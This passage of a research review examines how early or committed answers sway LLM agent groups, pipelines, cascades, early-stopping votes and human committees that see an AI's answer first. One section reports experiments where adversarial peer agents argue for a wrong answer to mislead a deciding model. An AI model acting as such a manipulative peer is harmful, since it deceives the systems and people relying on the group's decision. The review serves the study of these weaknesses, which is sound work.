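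Networks also changed the critical mass when the committed agents held random positions. For GPT-4o, the median critical mass for displacing the preferred word was 17% when all agents could meet and 12% when each agent had only four links. For Phi-4, the median fell from 29% to 13%, but for Llama it rose from 24% to 31%. Depending on the model, a test in which all agents can meet may therefore make a system look more robust than it is.

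### When 10% barely moves the average

A study from the same month seems to contradict these results. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small open models revise a belief after reading one other agent's view. The belief was the probability that a claim was true. Dhayalkar turned these measurements into an update rule for each model and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. Up to 10% of the agents were committed, with beliefs fixed at 0.95.

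The committed agents moved the group's average belief by at most 0.15, but they made consensus less common. As their share rose from zero to 10%, the proportion of runs ending in consensus fell from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 91% to 70% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 100% to zero for Llama 3.1 8B.

The fall in consensus may partly come from Dhayalkar's definition of it, a standard deviation below 0.12. If the calculation includes the committed agents, a group with 10% of its agents committed at 0.95 would fail this criterion whenever all the others agreed on a number below 0.55. This explanation is less convincing for Llama, whose groups' numbers stayed high on true claims but never counted as reaching consensus.

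The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Passaro and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a partner's word | Judge whether a claim is true |
| Answer | One of two words | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Points for matching | Yes | No |
| Models | Four, the smallest with 14 billion parameters | Eight, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters |
| What an agent uses | Its last five encounters | Its current belief and one peer's |
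| Starting point | Everyone agrees on the other word | Average belief of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 |
| Time limit | 100,000 rounds | 30 rounds |
| Committed share | Whatever it takes | At most 10% |

The 10% limit on committed agents may explain much of the conflict. In the calculation with a memory of five and no preference, the critical mass is 17%. A committed minority of 10% would convert only about 1% of the other agents, but its presence would prevent full agreement. A naming-game study that tested no more than 10% might therefore have reached the same conclusion as Dhayalkar, that committed agents divide a group without winning it over.

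Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B appears in both kinds of experiment. In *Indirect tipping*, committed minorities could tip groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents, and one change of word required 17% of the group to be committed. In Dhayalkar's simulations with the same model, committed agents making up 10% of the group moved its average belief by only about 0.03.

The short time limit probably matters less than it seems to. If each agent moved halfway towards the belief of one random partner per round, committed agents making up 10% of the group would pull the others from 0.50 to about 0.85 within 30 rounds. The real models moved far less because they don't simply average their beliefs with their partners'. Their beliefs also drift on their own, in a direction that depends on the model and the claim. An ordinary agent meets a committed one in only about one round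 in ten, and its belief can drift back in the other nine. This would keep the average nearly constant, while agents that had just met a committed one would hold different beliefs from the rest. In some groups, the average also had little room to rise. With neutral wording, groups of the two smallest models ended above 0.9 on average.

Some update rules require no critical mass. In models where agents copy someone at random, a single committed agent can eventually win over everyone, as Baronchelli (2018) notes in *The emergence of consensus*. Naming-game agents are harder to convert because they remember several encounters, so one partner with a different word is rarely enough to change their choice.

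Time affects critical mass in other settings. When Shymanski and colleagues ran their simulations for 5,000 steps instead of 200, the critical mass fell. Ashery and colleagues gave most of their groups only 30 rounds to change, so some of the critical masses they reported might have been lower over the 100,000 rounds that Passaro and colleagues allowed.

Nobody has yet changed these features one at a time. Giving Dhayalkar's agents two words to choose from, or raising the committed share to 40%, would test the most obvious explanations. All the naming-game experiments award points for matching, so it is also unclear whether those points make groups of language models easier to turn. The points give an agent a reason to give up its own word for its partner's, and an agent judging a factual claim has no such reason.

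The papers' claims about networks conflict less than their titles suggest. Dhayalkar compared whole networks and found that connectivity had almost no effect on the final average belief. That analysis doesn't test whether ten committed agents with many links have more influence than ten with few, and Passaro and colleagues found the largest effect in that comparison.

### Being early and never changing

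The critical-mass experiments show that committed agents can change a group's decision even if they arrive after it has agreed, provided that there are enough of them and they never switch. The group-size experiments by Flint and colleagues show that an early lead could decide the word in a small group even though no agent was committed to it.

An agent that is both early and committed should have more influence than one that is only early or only committed. When agents remember five partners and follow the majority, committed agents must make up 17% of the group to overturn an established word. In a large group with no established word, almost any committed share will eventually win if the other agents' opening choices are evenly split. If 10% of the group is committed, their word should win as long as at least about 36% of the other agents also open with it.

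An existing preference can outweigh this advantage. If the other agents switch only after four of their last five partners have said the new word, about 83% of them would have to start out using it for the group to adopt it, compared with 87% without committed agents. Early committed agents therefore have the most influence when the group is undecided, and add little when its members already lean strongly the other way.

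These figures come from idealised agents, and no experiment described here tests them by placing the same committed agents in the same group both before and after it has agreed. Dhayalkar's committed agents are always present from the start, so their effect can't show whether timing matters. First speakers in debates don't provide this test either, because they can change their answers in later rounds.

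*Indirect tipping* varies how long commitment lasts, but only in groups that have already agreed. When three words were available and a direct change was possible, the committed agents could stop early and the group would still complete the change in 66% to 84% of cases. Committed agents therefore need to hold their position only until enough others have switched. If they stopped too soon, the group sometimes settled on the third word.

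Commitment can also protect an existing decision. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* (2012) models groups with committed agents on both sides. If enough agents are committed to one answer, adding committed opponents changes the group gradually instead of causing a sudden takeover. If that answer is wrong, the agents committed to it would also make it harder to correct.

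## How do early answers affect pipelines and votes that stop early?

In the experiments so far, an early answer gained influence only if other agents followed it. Some systems give early answers influence by design. In a pipeline, later models have to build on the first model's output. In a model cascade, a strong model never receives a question that a cheaper one has already answered with enough confidence. A vote that stops early leaves out the agents that haven't finished.

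### How often an upstream error survives review

The first model in a pipeline can limit what the rest of the pipeline can do. Suppose it shortlists five of fifty possible diagnoses, and the right one is on the list 90% of the time. If a second model picks the right diagnosis 95% of the time when it is listed, the pipeline is right about 86% of the time. Improving the second model cannot raise this above 90% unless that model can add to the list.

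Where later agents can correct earlier ones, an error survives unless an agent notices it and the revision fixes it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) expresses the error rate after review in a formula equivalent to

e′ = e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fb.

Here e is the error rate before review, d is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer flags, and r is the share of those that the revision corrects. The second term is the error that review adds, where f is the share of right answers that the reviewer flags and b is the share of those that the revision makes wrong.

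*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) measured all of these on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved each problem once and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once, with access to the reviewer's critique.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers flagged (of 48) | Wrong answers corrected | Still wrong | Right answers broken (of 52) |
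|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 41 | 9 | 39 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 12 | 36 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 48 | 0 |

Every reviewer left at least three-quarters of the errors uncorrected. Gemini flagged 85% of its own errors but corrected only 22% of those. It also flagged 35% of its correct answers and changed 17% of those to wrong answers. The formula gives an error rate of 0.48 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.22) + 0.52 × 0.35 × 0.17, or about 42%, down from 48%.

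A better set-up might catch more errors, because the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, and 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances. With 100 problems, the difference in final accuracy between the first two reviewers could be due to chance.

Other studies also find that noticing an error is easier than fixing it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) distinguishes errors that a later agent passes on unchanged from errors that the agent notices but replaces with another wrong answer. According to Tanveer, 53% to 94% of the revisions made after an agent flagged an error in that study were wrong. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models took a test with objective answers. They revised their wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, but their accuracy hardly improved.

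How many errors survive also depends on the task and on which model goes first. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested pipelines in which a planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves it with the proposal in view, and a critic gives the final answer. When GPT-4o was the planner, 213 of its 526 proposals on AGIEval, a set of exam questions, were wrong, but only 84 final answers were. At most 39% of its errors survived. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, 162 proposals and 136 final answers were wrong, so at most 84% survived. These are upper limits because later agents may have introduced some of the final errors.

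When the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was the planner, later agents made almost no net difference on AGIEval. Gemini made 58 errors in 789 proposals, and 57 final answers were wrong. Putting the best model first produced the fewest errors, but later agents corrected few of the ones it made. The questions Gemini got wrong may have been too hard for the other models as well.

### Where to check a pipeline

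An error can become harder to recognise as later agents build on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) illustrates this with a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst agent calculates a yearly increase from the wrong figure, and a writer agent attributes the increase to supply-chain problems. A reviewer agent, which has no access to the company's filings, finds the report consistent and approves it.

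Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher agent's output across 140 questions. Without further checks, 60.7% remained in the final report. This fell to 16.2% when a program compared the figures with reference values after each of the first three agents and passed on corrections. When the program ran only once, on the final report, 58.4% remained.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, though, because no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it flagged.

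The catch rates at each handoff are better evidence. The three checks caught 75%, 52% and 11% of the planted figures, in that order, and Singh and Pawar take this to mean that an error is nearly impossible to catch once it is part of a narrative. But only about 25% of the planted figures were still in the text by the third check. If everything it caught was among these, it caught about 43% of the errors it could have caught, compared with 78% for the first check and 74% for the second. Checking early still works better, but late checks are more effective than the raw catch rates suggest.

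Later agents sometimes have the evidence they need but don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the first error and its first visible symptom. In one of the systems, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it. The study covers only failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents catch such errors in time.

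Another option is to withhold the earlier answer. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), when the upstream answer was wrong, the receiving model did at least as well without it on each of three benchmarks. Using a receiver from a different model family helped further. But the wrong answers aren't known in advance, and withholding every answer also removes the correct ones.

### When a confident cheap model answers alone

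A model cascade, which is unrelated to an information cascade, sends every question to a cheap model first. If the cheap model's confidence c reaches a threshold t, the system returns its answer. Otherwise it passes the question to a stronger, more expensive model. The share of questions that the stronger model never sees is P(c ≥ t), and the share of all questions that the cheap model gets wrong without any further check is

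P(c ≥ t) × (1 − accuracy when c ≥ t).

Pipelines and votes that stop early both depend on the model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a cheap model answers 1,000 questions, 200 each at 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% confidence. If it is perfectly calibrated, it gets 250 wrong. An overconfident model might give the same answers but add 1 to the log-odds of each confidence level, so that it reports 77%, 83%, 89%, 94% and 98%.

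| Threshold | Calibrated: questions the stronger model never sees | Calibrated: wrong answers among them | Overconfident: questions the stronger model never sees | Overconfident: wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 600 | 90 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 80% | 400 | 40 | 800 | 160 |
| 90% | 200 | 10 | 400 | 40 |

At a threshold of 80%, overconfidence doubles the number of questions that never reach the stronger model and quadruples the errors among them. If the stronger model correctly answers 90% of the questions it receives, the whole system is right 90% of the time with the calibrated model and 82% with the overconfident one.

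This kind of overconfidence is easy to correct by raising the threshold. At a threshold of 90%, the overconfident model keeps exactly the same questions as the calibrated one at 80%. Developers can find the right threshold by testing the cheap model on questions with known answers, as long as those questions are similar to the ones it gets in use.

Changing the threshold doesn't help if confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time at every confidence level. If it keeps 400 questions, it gets 100 of them wrong instead of 40. With a higher threshold, it would keep fewer questions but still get a quarter of them wrong.

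Some systems similarly use confidence to decide whether to hold a debate. *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, DOWN, which starts a debate only when initial confidence suggests that more discussion is needed. If the first answer is wrong but given with high confidence, other agents get no chance to object.

When a cascade passes a question to the stronger model, it can include the cheap model's answer or leave it out. In the calibrated example with a threshold of 80%, the cheap model is right on only 65% of the questions it passes on, compared with 75% overall. This lower accuracy is a reason to leave its answer out.

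### When it is safe to stop a vote

If agents vote independently and can't change their votes, a system can safely stop collecting votes as soon as the remaining ones can't affect the result. In a vote among five agents, three matching answers are enough. Stopping at the first two matching answers takes fewer votes, but it can change which answer wins.

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Two are fast and right 50% of the time, and three are slow and right 70% of the time. Half the time, the fast agents agree, and they are then as likely to be wrong as right. The other half of the time they split, and the first slow agent decides. The group is therefore right

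0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 60% of the time.

If all five vote, the right answer needs three votes. It needs only one from the slow agents if both fast agents are right, two if the fast agents split, and all three if both are wrong. This gives

0.25 × 0.973 + 0.5 × 0.784 + 0.25 × 0.343 = 72%.

| When the vote stops | Fast agents vote first | Slow agents vote first |
|---|---|---|
| Two matching answers | 60% right, 2.5 votes on average | 78% right, 2.4 votes on average |
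| Three matching answers | 72% right, 4.1 votes on average | 72% right, 3.9 votes on average |
| All five have voted | 72% right, 5 votes | 72% right, 5 votes |

On a yes-or-no question, stopping at two matching answers gives the same result as a majority vote among the first three agents to finish, so accuracy depends on which agents those are. The group does worse than a single slow agent would if the fast agents are among the three. If all three are slow, it does better than the full group, because the fast agents' votes are no better than random guesses.

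The safe rule relies on votes being final. In a debate, three agents that agree in the first round might change their votes after hearing the other two, so stopping after that round can change the result.

Longer discussion doesn't always help. In the RoundTable experiments, Cho and colleagues found that groups dividing up goods often did best in the middle rounds. Using cues in the agents' language to decide when to stop brought performance 13% closer to the best achievable and halved the number of rounds. This rule ends a conversation when it has stopped being useful, rather than when a few agents already agree.

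### Consulting reliable agents first

Liu and colleagues combine the safe stopping rule with a chosen voting order. Their method, Efficient Majority-then-Stopping (EMS), consults agents in descending order of estimated reliability and stops once more than half of all the agents have given the same answer. They tested it with nine models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

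With all nine models voting, the group was right 86.38% of the time. EMS matched that accuracy while consulting only 6.10 models on average. The safe stopping rule needed 6.52 models when it consulted them in random order, so most of the reduction came from stopping early, and the order accounted for only about 0.4 of the 2.9 fewer models. When Liu and colleagues consulted five random models and stopped whether or not the models agreed, accuracy fell to 84.37%.

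EMS has no access to the correct answers, so the better-performing version rates each model by how often it has agreed with past group decisions. A model that is often right when the majority is wrong would get a low rating. Low ratings may also persist, because EMS queries a low-rated model only when the models queried first disagree, and any model is more likely to be in the minority on such contested questions.

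Under the safe rule, a poor rating can make the vote take more computation but can't change its result. If a developer instead stopped the vote at two matching answers, the same ratings would also affect the result.

### Are answers that arrive sooner more accurate?

The fast agents in the five-agent example are less accurate, but when one model attempts the same question several times, its faster attempts are often more accurate. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it*, found that a reasoning model's shortest attempt at a question was up to 34.5% more accurate than its longest. They then ran many attempts in parallel, stopped when the first three finished, and took a majority vote among those three. This was consistently more accurate than an ordinary majority vote with the same amount of computation, and up to a third faster.

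*First Finish Search* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) accepts whichever attempt finishes first. With this method, DeepSeek-R1 was right on 82% of problems from the AIME, a school mathematics competition, which was a 15% improvement on its usual accuracy. A plausible reason is that the model spends longer backtracking and trying other approaches when an attempt has gone wrong.

The advantage depends on wrong attempts being slower. Running more attempts increases the benefit when they are slower and the harm when they are faster. Suppose a model gets a question right in 70% of attempts, and the system runs five in parallel and uses the first answer to finish. If wrong attempts always take longer, the first answer is wrong only when all five are, so the system is right 99.8% of the time.

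Now suppose the question has a tempting shortcut, so that wrong attempts always finish first. The first answer is right only if none of the five attempts takes the shortcut, which happens 17% of the time. A majority vote is right 53% of the time among the first three to finish and 84% of the time among all five. Averages over a benchmark can hide questions like this if short attempts do better on most of the others.

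The results also compare attempts by the same model at the same question, so they don't show that the fastest of several different models is the most accurate. A model may finish first because it has better evidence, but it may also be smaller or run on a less busy server.

### An agent that decides after hearing the others

A system can let one agent read the others' answers and decide for the group instead of counting votes. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily other agents can mislead this representative. The representative read answers and short justifications from five peers, then answered without explaining its choice. Some of the peers were adversaries instructed to argue for the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the representative was right on economics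 and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro when every agent was a copy of the same model.

| Peers | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 61.0% | 72.8% | 66.0% |
| Five honest | 55.5% | 61.5% | 75.0% | 67.0% |
| One adversary, four honest | 55.5% | 61.5% | 75.0% | 67.5% |
| Two adversaries, three honest | 53.5% | 57.0% | 73.5% | 63.5% |
| Three adversaries, two honest | 49.0% | 36.0% | 66.0% | 57.5% |
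| Four adversaries, one honest | 44.5% | 17.5% | 54.5% | 43.5% |
| Five adversaries | 40.0% | 0.5% | 41.5% | 35.0% |

One or two adversaries had little effect, but accuracy fell faster once they were in the majority. Each adversary also replaced an honest peer, so the drop reflects the loss of good advice as well as the influence of bad advice.

A majority vote among the peers would have done worse, because three adversaries that all give the same wrong answer would win every vote. GPT-4o, as the representative, still chose the right answer 66% of the time. The representative therefore gives some protection, although how much varies greatly between models.

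The reasoning model o4-mini was vulnerable too. On questions about race that the text didn't give enough information to answer, it correctly said the answer was unknown 98.6% of the time with two adversarial peers, but only 66.8% of the time with three.

The length of an argument also mattered, mainly on questions about gender that the text clearly answered. Ko and colleagues had a single adversary write between one sentence and three paragraphs, while each honest peer wrote one sentence. The longest arguments reduced Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on these questions from 81% to 72%, but by less than two points in every MMLU-Pro subject group.

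Ko and colleagues suggest that one long-winded adversary can do as much damage as additional adversaries. But on the gender questions, adding a second adversary with a one-sentence argument reduced the same model's accuracy to 65%, a larger drop than the longest argument from one adversary caused.

The experiment shows how much a group of agents that have already committed can sway the one that decides last. It doesn't test whether the first peer to answer has more influence than the others, because the peers' answers appeared in random order.

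## What happens when a human committee sees the AI's answer first?

When members of a human committee see an AI's answer first, as the grants panel described earlier did, they may keep their own judgements close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Advice to one person can be judged by whether it makes that person more accurate. In a committee, the same answer can pull every member the same way, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most members share.

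### Three members and one AI

Suppose three members vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the committee members' mistakes. If no member follows the AI, the committee is still right in 78.4% of the cases where the AI is wrong.

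Now suppose each member sees the AI's answer first, adopts it half the time and otherwise judges as before. A member is right 85% of the time when the AI is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong. Majority voting exaggerates both figures, to 93.9% and 28.2%. Overall, the committee is right

0.8 × 93.9% + 0.2 × 28.2% = 80.8% of the time.

The committee's accuracy rises 2.4 points overall but falls 50 points on cases the AI gets wrong, where members most need to disagree with it. Changing how often members follow the AI wouldn't help much. Accuracy is 80.4% if they follow it a quarter of the time and 80.3% if they follow it three-quarters of the time.

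A member who only wants to cast the right vote should always follow the AI, because it is right 80% of the time and the member is right 70% of the time. If all three members do this, the committee is also right 80% of the time and never corrects the AI. This is an information cascade started by the AI's answer. Copying raises each member's accuracy by ten percentage points but the committee's by less than two.

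In larger committees, following the AI half the time makes the group less accurate.

| Members | Accuracy if nobody follows the AI | Accuracy if each follows half the time | Accuracy on the AI's errors if each follows half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 28.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 82.6% | 23.5% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 83.0% | 17.2% |

As the committee grows, its accuracy would approach 100% if nobody followed the AI and 80% if each member followed it half the time. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) derive a similar limit for committees of AI agents, where shared errors keep a majority vote's error rate above zero however many agents vote.

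The AI's answer can have this effect even if it isn't on the committee's agenda. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many forecasters may privately consult the same AI. If panel members did this before a meeting, their agreement would seem independent.

### Committees of trainee doctors

The example assumes that members make independent mistakes until they see the AI's answer. Real members often find the same cases hard, and an AI can then make their errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 336 medical trainees classified 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. The researchers randomly assigned them to see an AI's output during training, during diagnosis, during both or not at all. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

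The researchers then calculated how every possible committee of three from the same group would have voted. They compared these committees' accuracy with that of committees whose members were equally accurate but made independent errors.

| When trainees saw the AI | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Committee accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
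| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Shared errors reduced the performance of committees without AI by 5.1 points. The loss was only 2.3 points when trainees saw the AI during diagnosis, but 6.4 points when they saw it only in training. Without AI, when a trainee misjudged a scan, about 47 of the other 83 in the group had also misjudged it, compared with about 27 expected if errors were spread evenly across scans. With AI during diagnosis, these figures were about 26 and 20. The AI apparently prevented many mistakes that the trainees would otherwise have shared.

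The trainees also didn't follow the AI blindly. Those who saw it only during diagnosis disagreed with it on 67% of the scans it got wrong and 23% of those it got right. There were only two possible diagnoses, so these trainees were right on 67% of its errors, compared with 35% for members in the worked example.

These results come from only five AI errors. The committees were formed in the calculation, so no member heard another's opinion. The trainees saw the AI's output alongside the scan, so the experiment doesn't test whether judging the scan before seeing that output would have helped.

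*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) studied real discussions in 391 small groups. Before the discussion, a chatbot helped some participants think through their own views but gave them no answer. Their groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality than groups without this preparation, and the benefit was greatest where members disagreed. An AI can therefore take part early without giving members an answer to anchor on, although better discussions don't guarantee more accurate decisions.

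### Judging before or after the AI

The most direct test of order used individual clinicians. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

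| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps, a significant difference. Because the AI working alone outscored the unaided clinicians, anchoring on it should help on average. The overall scores don't show which order is better when the AI is wrong.

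The AI may also have anchored on the clinicians, because it received their answers along with the case when they went first. In a later check of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The clinicians who judged first therefore received a less independent second opinion, which could explain part of their lower score.

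People who make their own judgement before seeing an AI's answer can still move towards that answer. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. On average, they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, and they seemed to move further under time pressure. If three committee members each moved halfway, averaging their final estimates would cancel some of their own errors, but half of the AI's error would remain. Judging first at least leaves a record of what each member thought before seeing the AI's answer.

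Experienced people resist wrong advice better. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If readers given a wrong suggestion made errors independently of each other, a majority vote of three would be right about 10% of the time with inexperienced readers and 43% with very experienced ones.

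In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without an AI. Of the scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

An AI's answer also discourages people from admitting they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. On a committee, an uncertain member who would have abstained may therefore vote for the AI's answer, and the other members lose a sign that the case is difficult.

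### Hiring and peer review

Experiments in hiring and peer review mostly vary whether people have access to an AI, rather than whether they judge before or after seeing its answer. In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), an AI interviewed every candidate, but only some recruiters saw its report. The hiring managers who interviewed the candidates later never saw it. The report therefore couldn't directly anchor the managers' judgements, although managers couldn't hire a good candidate whom a recruiter had already rejected.

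An AI label can also change how people work before they look at a case. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists' case lists showed which examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Some radiologists read all of those first with the AI-supported software, then switched to other software for the rest. The researchers had to change their analysis as a result.

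*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) used a judge-first design at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in which reviewers wrote their reviews before an AI commented on them. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% updated their review. Because the AI commented only on the reviews, this doesn't show how an AI verdict on a submission would have affected the reviewers.

In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned reviewers at another such conference, ICML 2026, to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews, but not for judging papers. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were almost identical. Since neither policy let reviewers ask an AI for a verdict, these similar results are weak evidence about anchoring. In a later survey,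 22.5% of the responding reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway. So even if a committee asks its members to judge before they see an AI's answer, some may already have consulted one.

### Does order matter when every member is human?

Research on human committees helps separate the effect of order from any special trust in AI. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first person to speak sways the decision on a paper. They chose 1,544 ICML 2020 submissions that seemed borderline and on which reviewers disagreed. For 755 papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and the most negative one to join later. For the other 789, they reversed the order.

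The requests worked fairly well. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of discussions in one group and 9% in the other. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second, so there was no sign that positive openers helped. The difference was not significant (p = 0.122), and the 95% confidence interval ran from 8 points lower to 1 point higher for the first group. Allowing for reviewers who ignored the request, that interval leaves room for a first-speaker advantage of only about two or three points.

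All the reviewers had written their own reviews before the discussion began, so the result applies to people who have already judged for themselves. Their scores moved closer together during the discussion, but the average hardly changed in either group. The result resembles GPT-4.1's behaviour in the moral debates, where the model rarely changed a verdict it had first reached alone. Stelmakh and colleagues also note that having a moderate reviewer open the discussion might have had a different effect, and that herding could have influenced what reviewers wrote without changing their scores.

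Earlier studies did find that the first proposal in a discussion predicts the group's decision. In two of the studies that Stelmakh and colleagues discuss, participants chose who went first. An assertive person may both speak first and argue more effectively afterwards, so those two studies can't separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the speaker's assertiveness.

Drug advisory committees offer a comparison because their members used to see earlier votes. These committees of outside experts advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve new drugs and devices. Until 2007, members generally voted one after another and explained their votes aloud. The FDA then switched to simultaneous voting, partly because it was concerned that members would follow earlier votes.

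Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used this change to estimate how often experts copied earlier votes. About half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but only 9% of the sequential votes were cast this way. A willing member has no reason to switch when earlier voters agree with her or are divided, so herd votes can be much less common than willingness to herd. Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones.

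*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* analysed 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous under sequential voting and 26% under simultaneous voting. The study attributes most of this difference to broader discussion before simultaneous votes. When members could no longer hear the others' votes and reasons before casting their own, they asked each other more questions and covered more topics. Once the analysis accounted for the range of topics, the remaining effect of the voting method was not statistically significant.

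These two explanations are compatible. In a panel of twelve, 9% of the votes is about one vote, and a single dissent prevents unanimity, so even rare copying could explain part of the drop.

A smaller share of the drugs recommended under simultaneous voting were later withdrawn or given a boxed warning about a serious risk. This suggests that the new method improved decisions as well as reducing agreement, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the FDA could also explain the difference.

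The order in which members speak before a vote can still affect the result when they vote simultaneously. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes at meetings of one FDA device panel. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. Early speakers may have persuaded the undecided members before the late speakers could make their case. If late speakers had simply copied earlier ones, they would have ended up in the majority.

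Hearing from others is still valuable. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, find that deliberation made the FDA's decisions significantly more accurate.

### When is it worth showing the AI's answer early?

In the worked example, showing the AI's answer early improves a three-member committee if the AI is right more than about 76% of the time. This threshold rises to about 82% for a committee of five and 89% for one of nine. These figures assume that each member follows the AI half the time and that the members' own errors are independent. If members tend to make the same mistakes, as the trainees in He and colleagues' study did, the committee is weaker and a less accurate AI can improve it. The AI's accuracy should therefore be compared with the whole committee's rather than the average member's.

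Even a very accurate AI could answer after the members have voted, so an early answer has to offer something that a later one can't. In the three-member example, the committee could vote privately and then accept the AI's answer unless all three members disagreed with it. The committee would then be right 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.8% when members see the AI's answer first and follow it half the time.

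Showing the AI's answer first may save time. In Everett and colleagues' study, clinicians took an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI answered first and 688 seconds when it answered second, though the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. A committee with only minutes to decide may have no time for a separate round of judgement before seeing the AI's answer. But time pressure also seemed to strengthen anchoring in *Stuck on Suggestions*, so a hurried committee may be less likely to notice when the AI is wrong.

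An AI can also point out facts that a committee would otherwise miss. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes research by Gürkan and Yan in which a chatbot gave teams extra information about their task. The chatbot improved information sharing and decisions most when it contributed early in the discussion. These results support giving a committee relevant facts early, which is different from giving it a verdict.

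Finally, people sometimes give good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure. AI assistance still didn't improve their average performance, because they underused it. An early answer might be harder to ignore. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes showing the AI's answer only when clinicians are unsure, because it helped most when they were uncertain and the AI was confident.

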